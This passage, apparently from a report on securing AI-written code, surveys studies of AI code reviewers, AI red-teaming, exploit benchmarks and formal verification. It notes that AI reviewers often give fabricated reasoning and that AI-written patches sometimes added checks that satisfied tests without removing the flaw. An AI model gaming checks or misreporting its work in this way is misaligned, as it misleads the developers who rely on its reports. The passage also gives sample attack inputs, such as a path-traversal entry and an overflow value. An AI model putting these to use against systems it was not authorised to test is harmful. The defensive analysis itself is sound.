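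Better tools miss fewer flaws and raise fewer false alarms, but Turing's result implies that no procedure can correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe. A tool that always finishes must therefore either miss some flaws of a given type or raise false alarms on some safe programs.

### Asking a solver for an attack

Some tools go further and look for an input that would trigger the flaw. They turn the question into a logical formula and pass it to an *SMT solver*, a program that decides automatically whether a formula can be satisfied. For the check without the final slash, the formula could be:

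> *p* begins with `/srv/uploads/42`, and *p* does not begin with `/srv/uploads/42/`.

A solver might return `/srv/uploads/420/a`. This is a *witness*, a concrete value that makes the formula true, and it shows the developer what is wrong with the check. If no such value exists, the solver can often prove that.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a solver to analyze AI-written code. They gave seven models 500 requests each, divided equally among memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. Their analyzer, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. It produced a solver witness for 1,055 findings, while the rest only matched a suspicious pattern.

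A typical finding was this line of C, which reserves memory for *n* whole numbers of four bytes each:

```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2^32. COBALT uses the solver to find an *n* such that 4*n*, after wrapping around, is smaller than *n*. One answer is 2^30 + 1, because four times that is 2^32 + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and may write more than a billion numbers.

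Blain and Noiseux call these findings "formally proven exploitable", but the witness does not prove that an attacker could exploit them. The formula lets *n* take any 32-bit value and leaves out the rest of the program, which might never allow an attacker to choose such a large number. On most 64-bit computers, C also does this multiplication in 64 bits, so the result would not wrap around for this *n*. The researchers wrote attacks for seven selected findings, and six worked. The seventh targeted an unpacking function with the same flaw as the running example, but Python 3.12 blocked it.

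On an earlier set of 250 programs, COBALT flagged 162, 90 of them with a witness. Two standard pattern-matching tools, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 19. CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs with a witness. Other standard tools flagged only two of them, both for a different problem in the same code. This could mean that the standard tools miss many flaws or that COBALT flags too much. CodeQL normally looks for a path from an untrusted source, and a short function written on request may not have one. Determining which tool was right would require an independent expert review of the 162 programs.

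Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes COBALT, so they benefit from this result. They also chose requests where a security mistake was likely and tested models well behind today's best, so their 55.8% is not the share of current AI-written code that attackers could exploit.

In a further experiment, the models reviewed their own code and recognized 70 of 89 programs as vulnerable. All 89 had a COBALT witness, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the models object to safe code, which is needed to judge a reviewer along with how many flaws it finds.

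### How many flaws AI reviewers find

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) provides the best recent measurement of how well AI reviewers detect vulnerabilities. The researchers collected 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into one of nine major projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. For most of these changes, they confirmed that an attack failed before the change, worked after it and failed again after the repair. Each AI reviewer saw the change, its description and the rest of the project, but no project history. A reviewer got credit only if Claude Opus 5.5 judged that its report explained the cause of the flaw.

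Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The weakest of the eight models, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%. On average, the models found 73.1% of memory-safety flaws but 51.5% of logic errors. They also did worse when a flaw's cause was spread across several files.

In 68% of misses, the reviewer reported a different problem in the file that contained the flaw. One flaw in the download tool curl left a request pointing to memory that the program would later release. All eight models wrote about that file, but four reported that the program never released the memory. A developer who acted on that report could easily leave the flaw in place.

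Results on a company's private code were lower, though the models tested were older. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested models on confirmed vulnerabilities from their employer, Airbnb. When shown the code changes that introduced 40 flaws, GPT-5.5 found 52% of them, Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Opus 4.7 found 18%. When searching existing code for 49 flaws, Sonnet 4.6 found 71%, GPT-5.5 found 61% and Opus 4.7 found 37%.

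The researchers' logs show how the models missed some flaws. For 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening any files. In three cases, GPT-5.5 reported no problems after reading a file with the same kind of unsafe YAML loading that Kimi-K3 wrote in the archive importer.

### False alarms and wrong reasons

Neither of these studies measured false alarms, because a report that doesn't match the known flaw may describe another real one. Even after the known flaws were repaired, the models in Yang and colleagues' test reported at least one problem in 60% to 97% of the changes, but nobody checked how many of those reports were right.

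The available false-alarm rates come from tests on single functions. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports that six general-purpose models flagged 15% to 46% of safe functions. A competing security model made by the researchers' company did better. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 64 vulnerable functions from real projects and their repaired versions. GPT-5.6-sol flagged 38% of the repaired functions, Sonnet 5 46%, GPT-5.5 49% and the small model Gemma 4 74%. An agent that can read the whole project may do better, since a function's safety often depends on code elsewhere in the project.

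Even a moderate false-alarm rate makes most alarms false when flaws are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 code changes contain a vulnerability, and a reviewer flags 75% of the vulnerable changes and 40% of the safe ones. It will raise seven or eight correct alarms and 396 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms will be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, that share would rise to about 13%.

AI models can also filter warnings from static analysis tools. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system that removed over 85% of the false alarms in a hand-checked sample from eight real projects. But the sample contained no confirmed flaws, so a filter that discarded every warning would have scored 100%.

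An AI model may correctly flag code as vulnerable for the wrong reasons. Hu and colleagues report that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, though their detailed results do not show how they reached that figure. GPT-5.5's scores in the same experiment are clearer evidence. They imply that it flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions, but it named the right type of flaw in only 16%. Most of its correct alarms would therefore have sent a developer looking for the wrong problem.

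In a larger experiment, the researchers had six models record each step of their reasoning in a fixed format, then used a program to check the steps against the code. Errors were about as common in the reasoning behind correct verdicts as in the reasoning behind incorrect ones. In 64% of the cases where the verdict was correct, it did not follow from the steps the model had recorded. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right. Text in the code, such as an outdated comment, can also mislead AI reviewers.

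### Whether more reviewers would be enough

Livshits argues that AI checkers cannot make AI-written code secure, because both the writing and the checking are probabilistic. The most valuable flaws tend to appear only after a long chain of unusual conditions, as in an error handler that runs only when two requests arrive almost simultaneously. A checker with a fixed budget will miss many of these flaws. Switching checkers changes which ones are missed, but still leaves many rare flaws for an attacker who keeps searching.

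The natural reply is to use several checkers that make different mistakes. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each of five models caught some vulnerabilities that the others missed. If the errors of the three best models in Yang and colleagues' test were independent, the share of flaws that got past all three would be

> 0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%.

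The three reviewers together missed 27 of the 265 flaws, or 10.2%. The table shows the effect on a program with 20 flaws, assuming that developers repair everything the reviewers find and that the 20 are drawn at random from flaws like those in the test.

| Reviewers | Share missed if errors were independent | Share actually missed | Chance that a flaw survives, if independent | Chance that a flaw survives, at the actual rate |
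|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 21.9% | 21.9% | 99% | 99% |
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 | 1.3% | 10.2% | 23% | 88% |
| All eight models | 0.02% | 8.7% | 0.4% | 84% |

Adding two reviewers to the first cut the number of missed flaws by more than half, but the next five made little difference. If the eight models' errors had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would have been about 0.05 out of 265. The actual number was 23. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this overlap could come from the judge wrongly rejecting correct reports.

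In other studies, too, different models made the same mistakes. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, using five prompts and running each three times. Every model found a path traversal flaw at least once, but none found a cross-site scripting flaw in a combined 90 attempts. Hu and colleagues' six models all missed the same 37 vulnerable functions and flagged the same 103 safe ones as vulnerable.

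Companies could reduce false alarms by acting only when several models agree, but they would then miss more vulnerabilities. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025), a panel of models that voted this way raised fewer false alarms than many single models, but it also detected fewer vulnerabilities than most single models.

Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 in a more thorough review system from Anthropic, at about ten times the cost. They tested it on 22 flaws that all eight ordinary reviewers had missed, and it found six of them. Using a newer model also helped. GPT-6 sol found 58 of the 117 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed.

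These results support Livshits's claim that a clean AI review doesn't guarantee the code is free of flaws, but defenders can also pay for the more thorough search and repeat it whenever a better model comes out.

Defenders can also look for reviewers whose mistakes differ from those of the model that wrote the code. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for how often a flaw gets past such a pair. Let *b* be the probability that the writer introduces a flaw in a given task, and *t* the probability that the reviewer then misses it. Averaged over tasks, the share of tasks in which a flaw escapes is

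> average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss mistakes on the same tasks where the writer tends to make them. Suppose *b* and *t* are both 38% on half the tasks and 2% on the other half. Each averages 20%, so if they were independent, 4% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw, but the true figure is 7.2%.

Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often a reviewer misses flaws introduced by the writer with how often it misses flaws from other sources. If it misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 15% of the others, the company should not use the 15% figure to estimate how many of its agent's flaws the reviewer will miss.

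Conventional static analysis tools are a promising complement to AI reviewers because their rules do not come from a model's training, though they cover only certain types of flaw. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines how AI auditors defer to evidence from static analysis. Because of this deference, a model that sees the tool's results first may repeat the tool's mistakes. To keep the two checks independent, a company should have the AI reviewer record its findings before it sees the tool's warnings.

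## Red-teaming by people and by AI

A static analysis tool or an AI reviewer can report a flaw that no attacker could exploit. A red team avoids most of these false alarms by attacking the running system and showing that the attack works.

### Setting up the exercise

Before a red team attacks the archive service, the company and the team should agree in writing on the scope, access and budget. The team might attack a copy of the service that holds invented files, and leave real customers and employees alone. The company could provide two ordinary customer accounts and the source code. Some attackers won't have the source code, but having it saves the team time, and code can leak. The budget might be two people for three weeks plus $5,000 for AI models.

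The two sides also need an unambiguous success criterion. The company could put a random string in a file in customer 420's folder, and the team would succeed if it read or changed that string from customer 42's account. Afterwards the team writes a report giving the cause of each flaw, an archive that triggers it and the steps to repeat the attack. The report should also list which parts of the service the team examined and which attacks failed, so that readers can tell whether an upload page with no reported flaws was tested.

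Attackers can exploit flaws that fall outside an audit's scope. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes two cryptographic systems that outsiders broke in 2026 because the developers hadn't completed the setup correctly. In one case, friendly hackers used the flaw to rescue about $1.5 million. Audits usually exclude that setup step, but zkSecurity, which sells audits, says a very simple AI prompt detects the mistake.

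### How an AI model searches

An AI model can carry out much of the same work. Suppose it has the source code and a test copy of the service, and the unpacking function accepts any path that begins with `/srv/uploads/42`. A search might go like this:

1. The model reads the code and notes where uploaded data reaches a dangerous operation, such as `write`.
2. It forms a guess. The check lacks a final slash, so an entry named `../420/invoice.pdf` should get through.
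3. It writes a script that builds an archive with that entry and uploads it as customer 42.
4. It runs the script and compares customer 420's invoice before and after. If nothing has changed, it uses the server's response to revise its guess, or looks somewhere else.

The last two steps distinguish this from the AI code review in the previous section. A changed invoice is evidence of a flaw even if the model's explanation is wrong.

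Searches like this take a lot of trial and error. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, the model Sol ran its test machines 13,283 times and crashed the Windows kernel 431 times to find its 116 bugs. Models also submitted many wrong reports. Between 79% and 86% of the reports from Sol, Opus and DeepSeek were correct, but only 47% to 60% of those from the other four models were.

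Sol's bugs cost about $37 each to discover and Grok's about $164. DeepSeek, a model that anyone can download, found 19 bugs for $11 each. The researchers estimate that software makers would pay $68,000 in rewards for those 19 bugs and $57,500 for Grok's 25, so DeepSeek's lower cost per bug doesn't simply reflect less important bugs.

### How strong AI attackers are

In August 2025, AI systems from seven teams competed in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which Team Atlanta won. The organizers had planted flaws in open-source projects, and the systems had to find and repair them without human help. DARPA announced that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, and also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152.

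Models have improved considerably since then. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities and its ability to exploit them.

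Mythos Preview was clearly much better at building exploits than earlier models. Epoch AI placed it about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, across about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

In CyberGym, one of these benchmarks, a model gets a description of one of 1,507 past vulnerabilities and must produce an input that crashes the program. The input counts only if it doesn't also crash the repaired version. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Because the model has the description, it only needs to trigger the flaw, though Anthropic calls this finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, which means it no longer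 distinguishes the best models from one another.

ExploitGym is harder. A model receives a description of one of 898 vulnerabilities, drawn from the Linux kernel, Chrome's JavaScript engine and other programs, and must exploit the flaw to run its own code and obtain a secret string. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow such an attack, even though the testers switch off the standard defenses. Epoch AI lists ExploitGym among the tests on which Mythos Preview made its largest gains.

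Complete attacks require many such steps in a row. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement in simulated attacks on whole networks. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it. According to Kang and Kim, Hugging Face described the July attack by OpenAI's agents as the work of an autonomous agent system from beginning to end.

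Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious published vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so the rise could come from more searching rather than better searching. In curl, whose developers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability.

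Weaker models can also find some of the same flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found three of six bugs linked to Mythos in 18 attempts that cost $61. Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), cheaper models together found 84 of 95 vulnerabilities that AI systems had discovered. Twelve scans divided among three inexpensive models found 70 of the 95 for $66. These tests are easier than a real search because someone has already picked code that contains a serious flaw. They still suggest that an attacker can find many of the flaws that the best model finds without using that model.

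The survey *SoK* (not the 2025 study of the same name) reports that by November, AI agents, including those running models that anyone can download, had shown expert-level accuracy in discovering and confirming vulnerabilities. A company therefore can't count on AI providers to stop attackers from using such agents.

Firefox, curl and the Windows kernel are mature, human-written programs that people have spent years searching for flaws. Code written mainly by AI is newer, so more of its easily found flaws probably remain. The many security advisories for the AI assistant OpenClaw fit this expectation, but they could also mean that more people have searched it. A proper comparison would give one red team equal budgets to search an AI-written program and a human-written one of similar age and purpose.

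### The gap between finding and fixing

A red team's findings protect nobody until someone repairs the flaws. Anthropic's own searches of open-source software show how far repairs can fall behind. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
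| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired in the original project | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside review, so some of the reported findings may be false alarms.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower count from VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 that it had not yet reported. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck used only the ledger's "fixed"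 label. Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the reported findings by Anthropic's count and about 4% of the valid entries by VulnCheck's.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) goes too far when it treats about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. An earlier analysis by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), provides better evidence for VulnCheck's concern. It identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

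People are the bottleneck at several stages. Someone has to reproduce each finding, decide whether it matters and write a report. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't do this as fast as its models produce candidates. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to check the reports again. Of 34 Anthropic reports on curl, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity and nine were awaiting assessment, according to VulnCheck. Claude's severity ratings were also unreliable. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

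The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which is compatible with curl's experience. The confirmed findings include real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. The firms also reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and the rest may differ.

AI-written repairs also need checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few repairs succeeded. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit the flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause.

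A company can usually fix its own code faster than volunteers can handle reports from outsiders. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from one Glasswing partner, Palo Alto Networks, had over five times as many patches as usual. Selecting reports carefully also helps get flaws fixed. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search, checks each flaw and attaches reproducible evidence before sending it to maintainers. It says they have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it sent.

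Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs in 2026 up to November 9. For the first half of the year, Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports known attacks using 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for vulnerabilities in general. A company with a long list of findings should therefore start with those an attacker could reach and use. Attackers choose flaws according to what they want to break into, so the company shouldn't assume that each remaining flaw has only a 1.3% chance of mattering.

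### What it means when a red team finds nothing

A working exploit proves that the code has a flaw, no matter who built the exploit. How strongly a failed attempt suggests that the code is secure depends on the red team's skill, access and budget.

Suppose the company hires a red team for one campaign, and an attacker later runs a campaign with the same skill, access and budget. If each campaign independently has probability *p* of breaking into this particular system, the chance that the red team fails and the attacker succeeds is (1 − *p*) · *p*. Nobody knows *p*, but this product is never more than 1/4. If *p* is large, the red team will probably find the flaw first, and if *p* is small, the attacker will probably fail too.

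With *n* red-team campaigns and *m* attacks, the chance becomes

> (1 − *p*)^*n* · [1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*].

The table gives the highest value this can take for any *p*.

| Red-team campaigns | Attackers' campaigns | Highest chance that every red team fails and an attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 100 | 95% |

These are the chances before the exercise begins. One campaign gives a useful guarantee against a single similar attacker, but almost none against a hundred of them. As in Anderson's race between two searchers, the guarantee depends on how much the defender searches compared with all the attackers together. This puts expensive human red teams at a disadvantage when attackers can use inexpensive AI. zkSecurity points out that a manual audit has a fixed budget, whereas an attacker can make ten weak attempts and still succeed on the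 eleventh.

The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who has better tools, stolen passwords or a method the team didn't know. Running more campaigns of the same kind helps little, because the new campaigns will tend to miss the same flaws.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The benefit of fixing the flaws a red team finds depends on whether attackers would have found the same ones. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often different people reported the same vulnerability. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, 12.7% were discovered independently more than once. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android, and an earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins had found just under 8%.

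These rates probably understate how often two searchers would find the same flaw, because a fix removes the flaw before others can find it. They also exclude flaws found by attackers, who don't report them. A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency gave a rare view of an attacker's own collection. The leak included five serious vulnerabilities, and Herr and colleagues note that only one had already been discovered in use by someone else and patched. Five is too few for a reliable rate, and the leaked tools may not be typical.

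AI seems to have made it more common for different people to find the same bug. In the mailing-list discussion *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) wrote that the Linux kernel's developers were receiving reports of the same bug from different groups within a few days. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that Samba receives more than one report for maybe a third of its valid security bugs. Not all of these discoveries are independent. CERT/CC, which helps coordinate vulnerability disclosure, warns that researchers talk to each other and sometimes look for bugs in the same places.

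A more controlled measurement comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), which ran a scanner twice on the same code with each of 24 model configurations. For each model, the researchers divided the number of security flaws that both runs found by the number that at least one run found. This ratio ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. If the ratio is *J*, the share of an average run's findings that also appear in the other run is

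> 2*J*/(1 + *J*),

which gives 52% to 91%. So if a company scans its code once with a model and fixes everything the scan finds, an attacker who scans the old version with the same model would find that between 9% and 48% of the flaws still work on the new one. Even at 91%, an attacker who finds five flaws has almost a 40% chance of having at least one that the company missed, assuming independence.

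Using several models helps the company. All the runs together found 265 security flaws, and the best configuration, running GLM-5.3, found 160 of them. Only 38 of the 265 were found by only one model. A company that runs all these models is therefore likely to have fixed most of what an attacker could find with any one of them. *HoF-Bench* also shows that using different models finds more than repeating scans with one model. One scan with each of the four leading models found an average of 68 of its 95 vulnerabilities, whereas four scans with the best model found 65.

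Finding and fixing flaws in its own code protects a company best against attackers who use widely available models in the usual way, provided the company searches first with a range of the same models. It protects much less against an attacker with unusual methods, like the one whose tools leaked from the NSA.

### Estimating the remaining flaws from overlap

The overlap between two teams' findings can also help estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws in the archive service, team B finds 10, and six of these are the same. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If its 10 findings are also half of all the flaws, the service has 20. Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

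In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up again. Researchers have also used it for decades to estimate the defects left after a software inspection, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes. That study uses a version by Chapman, which also works when there is no overlap:

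> estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1.

For the archive service, this gives 13 · 11/7 − 1, or about 19.4.

The method assumes that the flaws team A finds are no easier for team B to find than the rest. Real teams seldom meet this condition. For example, a program might have 100 flaws, 10 easy to find and 90 hard, and each team might have a 90% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team finds 13.5 flaws, and about 8.3 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives 13.5²/8.3, or about 22 flaws in total. The teams have found about 19 between them, so the company would expect about three more when about 81 remain.

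The error has the same source as the one in Ghanem's formula for code writers and reviewers. If *N* is the true number of flaws, and *a* and *b* are the two teams' chances of finding a given flaw, the estimate tends toward

> *N* / (1 + covariance of *a* and *b* / (average of *a* × average of *b*)).

When both teams favor the same easy flaws, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. If the teams deliberately search different parts of the program, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high.

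Agreement among the AI reviewers in Yang and colleagues' study was misleading. The other four models found only one flaw that the best four had missed, so a company that didn't know the true total might reasonably have concluded that almost none were left. But all eight models had missed the same 23 flaws.

False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and record an animal that doesn't exist. These "ghosts" never turn up again, so they add to the count but not to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* gives a simple case. If one list is complete and correct, and only a share *s* of the entries on the other are real, the estimate is 1/*s* times too high. If half the entries on that second list were false, as in some models' reports on the Windows kernel, the estimated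 total would double. The estimate also rises when two teams describe one flaw so differently that nobody recognizes the match. The company should therefore confirm each finding and trace it to its cause before counting.

There may be no fixed total to estimate. *PROBE* (2026) found that the results of repeated AI bug searches fit a model with a stable core of likely findings and an endless supply of rare ones. An overlap estimate mostly measures the core, so it largely misses the rare flaws that a persistent attacker can keep finding.

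A company can partly check a red team by planting known flaws in the code and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds only four of ten, its clean report on the rest of the code deserves little trust. Finding all ten is harder to interpret, since planted flaws may be easier to find than those that developers and coding agents leave by accident.

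## How generated code is proved correct

When a red team finds nothing, nobody knows how many rare flaws it missed. A proof can rule out one kind of flaw on every input, but until recently few companies could afford one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for every line of code, and that large projects took experts years. AI models now write many such proofs.

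### Proving that a copy stays inside its buffer

To unpack a file, a program copies bytes into a *buffer*, a region of memory with a fixed size. In a language such as C, a copy that is too long overwrites whatever lies after the buffer, and attackers have used this mistake for decades to take over programs. Here is a copying function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
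method Copy(src: array<bv8>, dst: array<bv8>, n: nat)
  requires n <= src.Length
  requires n <= dst.Length
  modifies dst
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> dst[k] == src[k]
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> dst[k] == src[k]
  {
    dst[i] := src[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` lines are *preconditions*, which the calling code must guarantee. Here, both arrays must have room for *n* bytes. The `ensures` line is a *postcondition*, which the function guarantees if the preconditions hold. In this case, the first *n* bytes of `dst` will match those of `src`. The `modifies` line allows the function to change `dst`.

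The tool can't check every pass of the loop separately because *n* could be any number. It relies instead on *loop invariants*, facts that stay true from one pass to the next, like the one in the earlier proof about the unpacking function. In plain words, the two here are "*i* is between 0 and *n*" and "everything before position *i* has been copied". The tool has to show that if both hold before any pass, they still hold after it.

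Dafny turns all this into *proof obligations*, the logical statements it must prove before it accepts the program. The main ones are:

1. **The invariants hold at the start.** When *i* is 0, it lies between 0 and *n*, and there are no copied bytes to compare yet.
2. **Reading `src[i]` stays in bounds.** The loop runs only while *i* < *n*, and *n* is at most `src.Length`.
3. **Writing `dst[i]` stays in bounds.** Similarly, *i* < *n*, and *n* is at most `dst.Length`.
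4. **Each pass preserves the invariants.** Since *i* < *n*, *i* + 1 is at most *n*. The bytes before position *i* already matched, and this pass copies byte *i*.
5. **The postcondition holds at the end.** The loop stops when *i* is no longer less than *n*. The first invariant says it is no more than *n*, so *i* = *n*, and the second invariant now covers all *n* bytes.
6. **The loop ends.** The difference *n* − *i* falls by one on each pass and cannot go below zero.

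For each obligation, Dafny uses an SMT solver to search for values that would make it false. If the solver shows that none exist, Dafny has *discharged* the obligation.

Now suppose the programmer forgets the second precondition, so nothing checks the size of `dst`. For the third obligation, the solver looks for values such that

> 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, *n* ≤ `src.Length`, and *i* ≥ `dst.Length`.

One solution is `dst.Length` = 16, `src.Length` = *n* = 17 and *i* = 16. These values are a *counterexample* because they make the function copy 17 bytes into a 16-byte buffer, writing the last byte just past the end. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) explains that Dafny can show such values for some failed obligations.

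Restoring the precondition makes the function pass, but Dafny must then prove that every call to it meets the precondition. If a caller takes *n* from a length field in an uploaded archive, Dafny will reject the call until the caller checks *n* against both arrays. An attacker who controls the length field therefore can't cause an overflow through any caller that Dafny has verified.

An obligation can fail on correct code because the proof lacks a fact it needs. Without the invariant 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*, the tool could assume only that *i* < *n* inside the loop, and it might report a failure at *i* = −1, a value the program never reaches. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) have an agent test its invariants on random runs of the program before trying to prove them. Seven obligations still failed after every attempt to make them easier for the solver,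 and all seven turned out to be false.

### Solvers and kernels

Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and SPARK (a subset of Ada used for high-integrity software) rely on SMT solvers. The programmer or agent writes the contracts and invariants, and the solver does most of the reasoning. It can verify the copying function without further help.

On larger programs, solvers can time out even when every statement is true. Wesselink and colleagues had Claude models, supervised by a person, verify 37 difficult algorithms in more than 74,000 lines of Dafny. In one algorithm, 36 proof obligations timed out because the solver had too many facts to consider at once. Hiding most of the definitions and proving the necessary facts in separate *lemmas*, or helper theorems, eliminated all 36 timeouts.

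Lean, Rocq and Isabelle instead have a small program called a *kernel* check every step of a proof. In Lean, if `h1` is the fact that *i* < *n* and `h2` the fact that *n* is at most the buffer's length, the proof of the third obligation is

```
Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le h1 h2
```

The name refers to a theorem that if *a* < *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, then *a* < *c*. The kernel checks that `h1` and `h2` match the theorem's two assumptions and that its conclusion is the statement being proved. People and agents rarely write out every step like this. Instead, they use *tactics*, which are programs that search for the steps. A faulty tactic can't establish a false theorem because the kernel checks what it produces.

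The two families therefore differ in their *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly for a claim to hold but is not itself proved. Dafny's includes the solver and the software that turns programs into formulas. Lean replaces the solver with a much smaller kernel but requires more detailed proofs. Anyone can also recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas a pass from Verus is a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus, as Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*.

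Even with a small kernel, a proof may depend on a lot of other trusted code. To prove something about a Rust program in Lean, Serbanuta and colleagues first translate the program into Lean, and a mistake in translation could make the proof apply to a different program. They ran the translated versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases and got the same output as the Rust originals every time. These tests are good evidence that the translation is correct, but they don't prove it.

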